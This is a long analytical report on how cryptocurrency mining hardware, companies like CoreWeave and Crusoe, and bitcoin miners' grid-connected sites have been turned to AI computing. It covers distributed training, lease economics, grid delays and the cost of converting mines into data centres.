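How much a 5.4-second exchange slows the work depends on how much calculation the cards do between exchanges. If each card processes 4,096 tokens per step, it must perform about 38 trillion operations. A gaming card that sustains 20 TFLOPS, a generous figure for most mining cards, would finish in 1.9 seconds and then wait 5.4 seconds for the exchange, spending about three quarters of its time waiting. An A100 running at half its official maximum speed would finish the same calculation in a quarter of a second and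 wait a fiftieth of a second for the exchange.

The example leaves out memory, since none of the gaming cards could hold this model in its training form. It also assumes that all eight cards can use their links at full speed at once, which a cheap motherboard may not support.

### Training with less communication

The obvious solution is to exchange results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each worker trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before they combine what they have learned. With eight workers, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

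In the example, a gaming card takes about 16 minutes to run 500 steps. A 5.4-second data exchange after that takes up less than 1% of the total time. Over home internet, the exchange would take seven minutes, or about 30% of the total, and compressing the data reduces that share. The link between sites is therefore less of an obstacle than it once seemed.

Developers have used such methods at a useful scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported good results with a refined method on models with billions of parameters. But the machines in Prime Intellect's run were data-centre servers with eight H100s each.

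The hardware mattered because DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory each worker needs. Every worker holds a full copy of the model and the extra data needed to train it, about 160 GB for 10 billion parameters. That would fill twenty 8 GB cards before counting working memory, and the cards would have to exchange data at every training step over the rig's low-bandwidth connections.

Dividing the model into groups of layers, one per card, could reduce the traffic between cards because each card would pass on only its results. Cao and colleagues took this approach for inference and needed 3.125 GB per second between cards. That is a small fraction of what data-centre links can carry, but about three times the capacity of the CMP 170HX's link. A rig could still work this way, but more slowly. The slow arithmetic and the electricity bill would remain, and it's hard to see why anyone who could rent newer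 chips would train a large model like this.

### What old cards are good for

The best recent evidence on old GPUs comes from a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that Cao and colleagues built and ran for a year. The V100 is a data-centre card, and the price of the 16 GB version they used had fallen to about $60 by March 2026. The researchers wrote their own software to spread models over many cards. Of the 58 incidents that interrupted the service, only eight were real hardware failures, and one of those was a GPU failure.

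With an 8-billion-parameter model and long prompts, the cluster processed about 224,000 tokens a second, 3.6 times as many as a single B200. On ordinary chat conversations, it processed only half as many as the B200. With a 70-billion-parameter model and long prompts, it processed 1,500 tokens a second, against 37,000 for a server with eight B200s.

The costs follow the same pattern. At American electricity prices, and with the purchase price spread over three years, the old V100 cards processed a million tokens on the small model for about $0.002, compared with about $0.01 on a B200. On the large model they cost $0.26, compared with $0.18 on B200s and $0.09 on second-hand H100s. These figures somewhat favour the V100s because they include only the price of the cards (about $7,700) rather than the whole cluster (about $22,000), whereas the B200 price is for a complete system. Even at the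 full cluster price, the small model would still be cheaper to run on the V100s.

A mining rig would probably do worse than this cluster. The V100s have tensor cores and more memory than most mining cards, and the researchers put them in proper servers with fast networking. They also tested only inference, so their results don't show that old cards can train models economically.

Old mining cards are best suited to jobs that fit on one card and can wait. These include running a small language model for a few users, sorting or summarising documents overnight, making images, and fine-tuning small models. Some newer training methods also create such work. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Scattered machines generated the attempts, and a separate group trained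 the model on them. Cards in a mining rig could also generate attempts for smaller models, with each card running its own copy of the model and rarely exchanging data with the others.

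## What did CoreWeave carry over from mining to AI?

If old mining cards are only good for small AI jobs, CoreWeave's success needs explaining. The company mined ether on Nvidia GPUs until September 2022. Four years later it was one of the largest GPU clouds, a business that rents out AI chips it owns. The popular explanation is that it turned its idle mining GPUs into an AI cloud. When CoreWeave listed on the stock market, it had to publish figures going back to 2022, which can be used to check that explanation.

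### From Atlantic Crypto to the cloud

CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of 27 March 2025 says the company began in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation. Its founders included three commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee. By their account, they started with a few Nvidia cards and kept adding more.

Ether lost more than 90% of its value during 2018. The slump cut the founders' income, but failing miners were selling their GPUs cheaply, and the company bought some. That year the founders also planned to diversify into rendering images for films and visual effects, which also runs on GPUs. They renamed the company CoreWeave in December 2019 and launched its cloud platform in 2020.

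Mining cards could do some of this early work. In March 2020 CoreWeave lent about 6,000 of its GPUs to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, to help the search for coronavirus treatments. Folding@home splits its simulations into pieces that separate computers can work on, and a rendering company can give each card its own frame. The cards don't need to communicate much in either job, so a mining rig's slow links matter less.

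Training large language models required different hardware from mining. CoreWeave supplied the computers for EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training it took about 320 GB of memory before any working space, as much as forty 8 GB mining cards hold. EleutherAI instead used 96 A100 data-centre chips, in twelve servers with fast links between them. CoreWeave's best-known AI project was therefore already running on data-centre chips seven months before the Merge.

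Accounts differ on when CoreWeave turned to AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the move as a response to falling crypto prices in 2022 and to the AI boom that began later that year. The Block says CoreWeave was already doing AI work before the Merge and increased it afterwards. The launch of CoreWeave's cloud in 2020 and the EleutherAI project both support The Block's version.

### Growth after mining

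CoreWeave stopped mining in September 2022, the month of the Merge. The prospectus gives these figures for the cloud business that remained:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs at year end | 17,000 | 53,000 | 250,000 |
| Data centres at year end | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Active power at year end | 10 MW | 70 MW | 360 MW |
| Revenue | $16 million | $229 million | $1.9 billion |
| Spending on equipment and software | $72 million | $2.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
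| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million |

Much of CoreWeave's growth came from Microsoft, which provided 35% of its revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Microsoft reportedly turned to CoreWeave so that OpenAI, which ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, would have enough chips.

The large losses in those two years came mostly from an accounting rule. CoreWeave had given investors rights that became more valuable as the company did, and it had to record the increase as a loss, $534 million in 2023 and $756 million in 2024. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $324 million, which excludes that loss, interest and tax. Interest cost $361 million and tax $119 million, so it would have lost money that year even without the accounting rule.

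In March 2025 OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.55 billion, and CoreWeave agreed to give OpenAI $350 million in shares. Later that month CoreWeave went public at $40 a share and raised $1.5 billion, less than the $2.7 billion it had first sought.

CoreWeave had revenue of $5.1 billion and a net loss of $1.2 billion in 2025. By mid-2026, according to The Energy Mag, it had 1.5 gigawatts of active power and contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts. It added nearly 500 megawatts of the active power in the second quarter, about 50 times its total at the end of 2022.

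EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of revenue, compared with 19% in 2024. CoreWeave also had about $132.5 billion in signed contracts still to deliver, and planned to spend $37 to $39 billion on equipment and buildings during 2026, almost three times its expected revenue for the year.

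### How much of the fleet had mined?

CoreWeave has not published a count of mining cards that moved to its cloud, but based on the table, they made up at most about 7% of the 250,000 GPUs in use at the end of 2024. That limit assumes that all of the roughly 17,000 GPUs in the cloud at the end of 2022, three months after mining stopped, had once mined ether and were still running two years later. CoreWeave added almost four fifths of the 250,000 in 2024 alone. Most of the 250,000 were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and only began shipping around the time CoreWeave stopped mining.

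The true share was probably well below 7%. The 17,000 chips included data-centre models such as the A100s, which CoreWeave had bought for cloud customers, and the company had probably retired some of its older cards by 2024.

CoreWeave's electricity figures give a rough idea of which GPUs it had in 2022. Ten megawatts for 17,000 GPUs is about 590 watts each, including a share of the server and cooling. A server with eight A100s can draw about 6.5 kilowatts, or 810 watts per GPU, so many of the cards must have been lower-power models. They could have been former mining cards, or workstation cards that CoreWeave bought for rendering. By the end of 2024 the average was 1,440 watts per GPU, which is about right for a fleet of H100s.

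Revenue per GPU changed even more. In 2022 the cloud earned about $930 per GPU, based on the number it had at the end of the year. In the last quarter of 2024 it was earning at an annual rate of about $12,000 per GPU. Using year-end counts makes both figures too low, because the fleet was growing, but that can't explain a thirteenfold difference.

The accounts contain little information about the cards that CoreWeave didn't move to its cloud. Its mining arm also managed machines for other people, so it may not have owned everything it ran. In 2022 the mining arm's investing activities brought in a net $1.1 million, so a large sale of GPUs that year is unlikely unless it also spent heavily on new ones.

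The old cards mattered beyond their numbers because they gave CoreWeave something to rent out in 2020, when it had no cloud customers and little money. A start-up without GPUs would have had to raise money to buy them before it could find out whether anyone wanted to rent them.

### What else came from mining?

Mining also left CoreWeave with some capital. At the start of 2022 the company had accumulated profits of $12 million, probably mostly from mining, since 2021 was a boom year for ether and its cloud business was still small. That was about a thousandth of what CoreWeave spent on equipment in 2023 and 2024.

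CoreWeave had bought Nvidia cards since its first year, so it already knew the products, but it is less clear that mining gave it any special standing with Nvidia. Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave in April 2023, with $100 million, after CoreWeave had stopped mining and demand for H100s had risen sharply. Nvidia invested another $2 billion in January 2026 and is also a CoreWeave customer. The prospectus says the relationship helps Nvidia diversify its customer base, which gives Nvidia a reason to favour any independent cloud company that can install chips quickly, whether or not it once mined cryptocurrency.

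Purchasing records also point to a break after 2022. CoreWeave's three largest suppliers accounted for 49% of its purchases that year and 90% in 2023. By then it was buying complete servers in bulk from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

**Sites.** CoreWeave's three data centres in 2022 had about 3% of the power it was using two years later. It rented most of the data centres it added from established data-centre companies. The main thing it kept from mining was its relationship with Core Scientific, a landlord that had once housed its mining GPUs. By the end of 2024, Core Scientific had agreed to supply more than 500 of the roughly 1,300 MW that CoreWeave had under contract.

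CoreWeave carried over some operating skill, since anyone who keeps thousands of GPUs running for years learns something about heat, faulty cards and automatic monitoring. But a dead card disrupts AI training much more than mining, and training clusters need far more wiring. CoreWeave estimates that a cluster with 32,000 GPUs can require 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and 80,000 connections.

CoreWeave quickly learned to run clusters for AI training. In June 2023, nine months after it stopped mining, one of its H100 clusters completed a standard training test in eleven minutes, a record at the time. By then it had run a cloud for three years and had worked with EleutherAI, so the result is better evidence of what it learned from cloud customers than from mining. In 2024 it hired senior managers from Google and Oracle, which had long experience of running clouds.

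The founders also understood energy markets, and the prospectus mentions the team's experience in managing the risk of power costs. That skill was useful in both mining and AI, but the founders developed it during their years as traders, before they owned any GPUs.

### Borrowing against chips

CoreWeave could not have grown so fast on its own money. It pays for its chips mainly with debt, in a sequence that the prospectus describes:

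1. A customer reserves GPUs for two to five years and agrees to pay whether or not it uses them. It usually pays 15 to 25% of the total in advance.
2. CoreWeave orders the chips at about the same time, so it seldom buys any without a customer. It pays on delivery and takes around three months to install them.
3. A subsidiary borrows most of the purchase price. The lenders' security is the chips and the customer's future payments.
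4. The customer's monthly payments go towards the loan, and CoreWeave keeps what is left.
5. When the contract ends, CoreWeave still owns the chips and can rent them out again.

The first big loan of this kind, in July 2023, was for up to $2.3 billion, and another for $7.6 billion followed in May 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in asset-backed debt by the end of 2024. That is the amount lenders had committed, but CoreWeave owed only about $7.9 billion at that point, according to its balance sheet.

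This way of borrowing dates partly from the mining years. CoreWeave issued secured notes in 2021, while it was still mining, and more in 2022. It raised $90 million from lenders in 2022, more than the $72 million it spent on equipment. But its cloud business was already two years old, so the notes don't show that the founders had financed their mining rigs this way.

The loans of 2023 and 2024 also depend on long-term contracts in which customers like Microsoft promise to pay for years, which a miner can't offer lenders. These loans are better described as a new lending product than as a practice carried over from mining.

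The loans were expensive at first. From May 2024, CoreWeave paid about 15% interest on the first loan, which was 9.62 percentage points above a benchmark rate of a little over 5%. CoreWeave said it would recover its cash investment in about two and a half years under the contracts it had at the end of 2024. That calculation counts customers' advance payments and leaves out interest, so the real payback time is longer.

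By June 2026 CoreWeave owed about $35 billion. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reported in November that the company would stop taking on new debt without collateral for now, and quoted an analyst who called it "a structurally challenged business". Customers now supply more of the money. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes them as becoming a key lender, with another $9 billion of prepayments expected.

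Whether the debt was wise depends largely on what a GPU can earn after its first contract ends. So far, CoreWeave has found new contracts for its A100s, and Intrator said in August 2026 that even its older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). But those prices reflect a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, the older chips will probably lose value first, and the loans will still be due.

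### Foresight or luck?

CoreWeave's founders may have seen early that GPUs would be worth more for cloud computing than for mining. They renamed the company almost three years before the Merge and had A100s running a large training job while ether mining was still profitable. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, they reportedly committed about $100 million to H100s, which was a gamble for a company whose cloud took in $16 million that year. CoreWeave's total equipment spending in 2022 was $72 million, but it pays on delivery, so much of the bill probably fell in 2023.

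One can argue that CoreWeave was lucky. In 2018 its founders wanted to diversify into rendering, which made sense as protection against swings in the price of ether and required no view about language models. Even in 2022 there was little sign of the growth to come. Only 20% of the cloud's revenue came from long-term contracts, and its largest customer provided 16%. About 88% of the growth in 2023 came from new customers. ChatGPT appeared two months after CoreWeave stopped mining, when H100s were scarce and the company had some on order.

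Other miners also expected AI to need GPUs. Hut 8 announced before the Merge that it would reuse its cards for AI, and Hive planned a GPU cloud, but both remained tiny compared with CoreWeave. CoreWeave stood out because it started early, bought data-centre chips while others were still trying to reuse mining cards, and then borrowed billions when a very large customer appeared.

The founders deserve credit for building a cloud that could survive without mining, though it is much harder to argue that they foresaw its size. If ChatGPT had arrived three years later, CoreWeave might well have been a modest rendering and AI company that had spent heavily on H100s. There is also a selection effect, since few people study the miners who made similar bets and failed.

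### Crusoe's route from bitcoin

Crusoe, which began by mining bitcoin on waste gas at oil wells, carried over even less equipment. Its mining chips were ASICs, so it had to buy GPUs for the AI cloud it started alongside the mines. In 2025 it sold the mining business, including more than 400 of its containers, to the bitcoin company NYDIG.

By then Crusoe was building a campus in Abilene, Texas, with a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. The buildings and chips were new, but Crusoe had learned in the oil fields how to find power and put up computing sites quickly. The Abilene land and its access to power came from another company, Lancium, which had raised money in 2021 to build bitcoin-mining campuses in Texas.

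## Why do AI developers want bitcoin miners' sites?

Lancium's land in Abilene was valuable to Crusoe because it came with access to power. AI developers have billions to spend on chips and buildings, but in much of the United States money alone won't get them several hundred megawatts from the grid within a year or two. Bitcoin miners already had large sites with working grid connections, and by late 2025 many were struggling to make money from mining.

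### Getting a large site onto the grid

A company that wants a large new grid connection asks the local utility or grid operator for a number of megawatts. Engineers study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, the utility has to plan upgrades, get them approved, and order and install the equipment before the site can draw full power.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all this takes between 2.5 and 5 years, depending on the region. Georgia and east Texas are among the faster places, at about three years. The researchers found no better record for large customers, so they used a proxy, the median time that new power plants needed from first request to operation between 2018 and 2023. A data centre may wait longer or shorter than a power plant in the same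 region.

One reason for the delays is that American electricity demand barely grew for almost two decades, so utilities and regulators got used to a slow pace. Another is that manufacturers of transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. Developers can't easily avoid the delays by building their own gas plants, because new turbines have waiting lists of four to seven years, according to Newkirk and colleagues.

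Even a finished connection is of limited use if the region has too few power plants. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) describes this problem at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres, but its July 2026 auction for that period attracted only about 525 megawatts of new supply. In Texas, the grid operator forecast in 2025 that AI and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031, equal to 36% of the state's record peak. High prices should encourage investors to build power plants, but each new plant lowers the price all plants earn, so investors may stop building before supply catches up.

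### What a year's delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues measure the cost of waiting as the revenue the chips could have earned in the meantime. In their model, a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 131 MW, including cooling. At a market rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, those chips would bring in $2.1 billion a year, or about $16 million per megawatt.

That figure is too high for a developer that can put off buying its chips. J.P. Morgan estimates $40 million per megawatt for a business with its own hardware and $9 million for a site that hosts other people's, which implies about $31 million of hardware per megawatt, or roughly $6 million a year over five years. Rent and electricity for the site would add perhaps $2.5 million a year. With these expenses deducted, a year's delay costs about $7 million per megawatt.

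The result depends heavily on the price of computing. At $1 per GPU-hour, the lowest price tested, the chips would not cover their costs, so a delay would save money. Speed is worth so much now because AI chips are scarce and rent for high prices. Developers who use their chips to train their own models may value speed even more, since they can lose customers to a rival if a model is late.

A developer can also avoid the queue by not connecting to the grid. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a private system of solar panels and batteries takes about two years to build. It was rarely the cheapest source of electricity in their model, but once they counted the lost computing time, it was the best option at 85% of the American locations they examined. That share fell to about 55% if gas plants took three years instead of four. The solar design behind these results runs entirely on direct current,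 and suppliers don't yet make all the equipment for it at scale.

Running a data centre on such a system would also be expensive. The researchers estimated that its power would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in west Texas, where the sun is strong, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. A mine with a good grid connection would let a developer pay the grid price without the wait.

### Falling income from mining

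Mining was becoming less profitable while AI developers were running short of sites. In April 2024, the number of new bitcoins miners received for each block halved. That alone would cut hashprice, the revenue miners earn per unit of computing power, nearly in half. Miners could make up the difference only if bitcoin's price or transaction fees rose, or if other miners switched off their machines.

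Bitcoin's price rose for a while, but so did the number of machines. On 22 November 2025, hashprice fell to $35.06 per PH/s per day, then a record low. In *Hashprice At All Time Lows*, Harper and Farahani blame a long fall in bitcoin's price, near-record-low transaction fees, and mining difficulty that had doubled since the previous low. Bloomberg reported at the time that total costs exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners in one survey.

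Miners can protect themselves by selling future hashrate at a fixed price, but this works best before a slump. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* for November 2025 reports that dollar prices for the following months' hashrate fell 16 to 18% in four weeks. A miner who had waited could lock in only a low income.

The slump continued in 2026. Hashprice averaged $31.27 in March, the lowest monthly average up to then, according to Hashrate Index. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reports a new record low of $25.93 on 29 November and then $19.04 on 6 December, during a crash in bitcoin's price. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell almost 11% in a day to $43,230, about a third of its October 2025 peak.

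Belov calculates that at $19.04, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, an Antminer S21 XP, a recent model, earns 77 cents a day after its power bill, while an older S19K Pro loses just over a dollar. The older machine makes a profit only if electricity costs less than about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

When miners switch off, Bitcoin automatically lowers its mining difficulty, which helps the miners still running. But the cut Belov expected in December was only 6.59%, which would raise hashprice to only a little over $20 if the bitcoin price didn't change.

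By then many large mining companies were already moving from bitcoin mining to AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that they were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year, and named rising energy costs as another reason for the shift.

### A megawatt of mining and a megawatt of rent

A miner's gain from switching to AI can be estimated for one megawatt used over a year. The Antminer S21 uses 17.5 joules per trillion guesses, according to Dallaire-Demers, so one megawatt powers enough of these machines to make about 57,000 trillion guesses per second (57 PH/s). Over a year they use 8,760 MWh, which costs $394,000 at $45 per MWh, the median electricity price in the Cambridge survey.

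| Hashprice per PH/s per day | Revenue per megawatt-year | Left after electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $19.04 (6 December 2026) | $397,000 | $3,000 |
| $31.27 (average for March 2026) | $652,000 | $258,000 |
| $38.08 (double the December figure) | $794,000 | $400,000 |
| $54.30 (end of 2024) | $1,133,000 | $738,000 |

At the December price, a mine with these fairly efficient machines has almost nothing left for staff, repairs or new equipment.

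The best recent example from the AI side is the AI developer Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, which started out mining bitcoin. TeraWulf (2026) expects $19 billion over 20 years for about 401 MW of IT capacity in Hawesville, Kentucky, an average of $2.4 million per megawatt a year. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* gives the site's utility capacity as 480 MW, so the rent is about $2.0 million a year for each megawatt from the grid. The second figure is fairer to compare with a mine's, because a mine uses nearly all its grid power for its machines.

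TeraWulf did not say in its announcement who pays for electricity. Tenants usually do under this kind of lease, and the comparison assumes that Anthropic will. If TeraWulf had to pay $45 per MWh, it would still keep about $1.6 million of the $2.0 million. The rent figure is also a 20-year average. Rent starts in stages as TeraWulf delivers the buildings and includes agreed increases, so the early years will probably bring in less.

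AI sites cost far more to build, which narrows the gap. At J.P. Morgan's figure of $9 million per megawatt of IT capacity, TeraWulf would spend about $7.5 million per megawatt of grid power. If it borrowed all of that at 10% interest and repaid it over 20 years, it would pay about $0.9 million a year per megawatt. That would leave $1.1 million a year per megawatt for staff, maintenance and profit.

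A miner who already owns the machines earns $3,000 on the same basis in December 2026, and would earn $400,000 if hashprice doubled. The lease is worth almost three times the higher figure. Hashprice would have to rise to just over $70, nearly four times its December level, for mining to earn as much per megawatt as the lease. It would have to rise further if the miner needed to buy new machines. A new mine costing $1.2 million per megawatt, the top of the Cambridge range, would need about $300,000 per megawatt a year to repay a five-year loan at the same interest rate, most of what it would earn at the doubled hashprice.

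CoinShares, an investment firm that specialises in digital assets, found that AI data centres return about three times as much per megawatt as bitcoin mining, according to an article reposted by CARNM, a commercial property association in New Mexico. This roughly agrees with the calculation above, which gives about two and a half times at the average hashprice for November 2025.

However, mining could earn more per dollar invested. At twice the December hashprice, a $1.2 million mine would earn back its cost in three years, while TeraWulf's average rent would take almost four years to cover construction, before interest. A miner with little capital and a small site might sensibly stay in bitcoin if it expected a recovery. For a miner with a large site and willing lenders, megawatts are scarcer than capital, so the lease is clearly better. The lease also fixes the rent for 20 years, while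 the mine's income depends on a price that fell by more than a quarter in the first week of December.

### How much power do the miners have?

The most useful estimate for AI developers is from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which in September 2025 counted about 6.3 gigawatts at mining companies' large operating sites and another 2.5 gigawatts under construction, according to CARNM's article. The operating sites alone would equal about 30 to 40% of the power used by the whole Bitcoin network, which Cambridge estimates at 16 gigawatts and TheEnergyMag at 22.

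The US Energy Information Administration found about 137 mines in the United States in 2023 and estimated that mining used up to 2.3% of the country's electricity, or a constant draw of about 10 gigawatts. That is more than Morgan Stanley counted at operating sites, but it includes small mines that are of little use to a developer who wants hundreds of megawatts in one place.

Companies' own totals tend to be larger because they include planned capacity. The miner Bitfarms said in November 2025 that an 18 MW site in Washington state was less than 1% of its "total developable portfolio", which implies a total of more than 1,800 MW. Much of that was presumably land and applications for power rather than working connections. Morgan Stanley's figure for operating sites is therefore a better guide to what a developer could use soon, though not all of those sites are suitable.

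Even 6.3 gigawatts would meet less than a fifth of the new demand that the Texas grid operator expects from AI and mining by 2031.

### Do miners bring AI capacity online sooner?

Morgan Stanley called mining sites the "fastest way to obtain electricity with the lowest execution risk". Wayne Highfield, director of operations at the mining company Megawatt, also argues that working with miners is faster, because new substations and transmission lines can take years to build. The reasoning is plausible, but miners and their investors profit when developers believe it. A proper test would compare how long former mines and new sites take to go from a signed lease to running the tenant's chips.

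Anthropic's lease at Hawesville is good evidence that developers want sites with power already in place, but it doesn't show that they want bitcoin mines in particular, because Hawesville was an aluminium smelter and never a mine. TeraWulf's chief operating officer, Nazar Khan, says the smelter used about 480 MW continuously for forty years and had five independent transmission lines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the site also has fibre-optic connections.

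The dates are also still plans. TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026, expects to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027, and aims to finish by early 2028. On this schedule, the project would take about two years. That is six months to three years less than Newkirk and colleagues estimate for a new grid connection, but no faster than their estimate for off-grid solar. TeraWulf still has to install transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment, some of which have long delivery times.

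Another TeraWulf project suggests that developers can sometimes move just as fast without an old industrial site. In 2025 TeraWulf formed a joint venture with the GPU cloud company Fluidstack to build a campus with 168 MW of IT capacity near Abernathy, Texas, on a site that apparently had no existing mine or factory. The partners planned to deliver the campus in the second half of 2026, one to two years after they started.

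Miners' early results were disappointing. In November 2025, more than a year after the first large leases, TheMinerMag (2025) named "slow-to-materialize HPC revenue" as one of publicly traded miners' main problems. HPC, or high-performance computing, is the industry's usual term for AI hosting. CoreWeave's capacity grew quickly, but it rents from both miners and conventional data-centre companies, so we can't tell from its growth which of them delivered faster.

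A mine's existing grid connection probably saves time if it can already supply an AI data center's full load without interruptions. A mine that still needs a larger substation, or whose contract lets the utility cut its power, offers much less advantage.

The price of the Kentucky site is another reason for caution. TeraWulf paid about $302 million, including a minority stake for the seller, or $0.6 million per megawatt. At the estimated $7 million per megawatt for a year's delay, that is the value of avoiding about one month's delay. A connection that reliably saved developers years should have sold for far more. Perhaps the seller didn't realise what it had, or perhaps the price was low because TeraWulf took on the risk of finding a tenant, which it did within five months, and of borrowing billions to build.

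## What must be rebuilt to turn a bitcoin mine into an AI data centre?

A grid connection brings power only as far as the site's substation. Beyond that, a typical mine has the cheapest equipment that will keep its machines running, but AI tenants want something much sturdier.

### From the substation to the rack

A conversion starts with removing the mining machines, so the building earns nothing until the tenant starts paying rent. Electricians then rebuild the power supply. In a typical mine, electricity reaches each machine by a single path, and a fault on that path cuts power to everything beyond it. AI halls usually have two paths, so engineers can repair one while the other carries the load.

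A converted mine also needs backup power. Adam Sullivan told DCD that Core Scientific adds batteries and generators to its old mining buildings. The batteries keep the servers running for the short time the generators take to start.

The cooling system also has to change. Most miners cool their machines by blowing outside air through them, and this already removes a lot of heat. An Antminer S21 draws about 3.5 kilowatts (kW) and is little bigger than a shoebox, so a set of shelves with twenty of them draws 70 kW, compared with around 10 kW for an ordinary data-centre rack. But blowing outside air through the machines isn't enough for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 GPUs that draws about 120 kW, and later models draw more. These racks need pumps that push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or other equipment outside to cool the liquid again.

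A full NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, more than four times as much as twenty Antminers, so the floor may need strengthening. GPU servers need cleaner air and a steadier temperature than ASICs, and most customers insist on good security. The site also needs fibre-optic lines that arrive by separate routes, so that one damaged cable can't cut off the tenant.

A converted mine mainly keeps its land, grid connection, substation and the substation's large transformers. Riot Platforms, a large American miner, kept more than these at its site in Rockdale, Texas, where it leased space in January 2026 to AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. TheEnergyMag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Rockdale already had a 700 MW grid connection, its own water supply and fibre, and that Riot planned to refit existing buildings.

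That conversion was quick. Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, says in MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that AMD received its first 5 MW in January. Riot finished the full 25 MW in the second quarter, on time and on budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* (2026).

### Why a site loses capacity

Corey Needles estimated that a 55 MW mine would shrink to half that or less if it were converted to meet the Tier III standard. Under that standard, engineers must be able to take any part of the power or cooling system out of service without stopping the computers.

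Suppose a mine has a 100 MW grid connection and four transformers of 25 MW each. The miner can run all four at full load, because if one fails, it only loses some mining output. A landlord that promises to keep running when one transformer fails can offer only 75 MW. If it divides the transformers into two separate systems, each able to carry the whole load, it can offer only 50 MW. Cooling and electrical losses might take 10 to 25% of that power, which leaves between 38 and 68 MW for the computers.

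Much of this loss is avoidable. With a fifth transformer, the landlord in the first case could use the whole 100 MW again, provided it had the money and the space. Needles was talking about a fixed piece of land, where generators and cooling equipment compete with the computers for room. Larger sites expect to lose much less:

| Site | Grid power | Power for computers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
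| Needles's example | 55 MW | 27 MW or less | Half or less |
| Riot's Corsicana campus, plan of August 2026 | 1,000 MW | 756 MW | 76% |
| TeraWulf's Hawesville site | 480 MW | 401 MW | 84% |
| Riot's Corsicana campus, lease of November 2026 | 1,000 MW, if unchanged | 910 MW | 91% |

The two Corsicana figures are for the same Texas campus, about 100 miles from Rockdale. Barchart's *Riot Platforms Re-Wires the Ledger for a $9B AI Power Play* gives the August plan. *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Riot leased the entire campus to an unnamed AI developer in November, as 910 MW of IT capacity. Unless Riot obtained more grid power, the extra 154 MW came from changing the design. More efficient cooling could account for some of it, and a tenant willing to accept fewer spares could account for the rest.

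Sullivan's description of Core Scientific's mines makes conversion sound easier than Needles's estimate does, but the two are compatible. Sullivan is describing the structure of the buildings, which he likens to Yahoo's "chicken coop" data centres, a once-fashionable design, with everything that mining didn't need stripped out. Needles is estimating how much computing a site can support once the missing equipment is added.

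Sullivan also says that many traditional data centres need a complete conversion too, because the newest GPUs are so dense and need water cooling. Sullivan competes with these data centres for tenants, but the rack figures support the claim, since a mine's power density is closer to 120 kW per rack than that of a hall designed for 10 kW racks.

### What the cost figures include

Estimates of the construction cost vary from about $2 million to $12 million per megawatt, largely because they cover different amounts of work. None includes the cost of the tenant's chips.

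| Project or estimate | Cost per MW | Type of MW | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corsicana, plan of 2025 | $1.9 million | IT | Two empty buildings |
| Rockdale, for AMD | $3.6 million | IT | Refitting existing mining buildings |
| Corsicana, lease of 2026 | $6 million | IT | Probably less than finished data halls |
| VanEck's estimate for new sites | $10–12 million | IT | Complete new construction |
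| Sullivan's estimate for Tier III | $10–12 million | Not stated | A data centre with full backup |

BitcoinMiningStock's *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) puts the cost of empty buildings at $214 million for 112 MW.

The usual estimate for converting a bitcoin mine into an AI data centre is $3 to $4 million per megawatt. It comes from *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) by VanEck, an investment firm that may own shares in the companies it discusses. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases and Built a Quarter* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) gives the figure as the general cost of conversion, but VanEck's only example is Riot's work for AMD at Rockdale.

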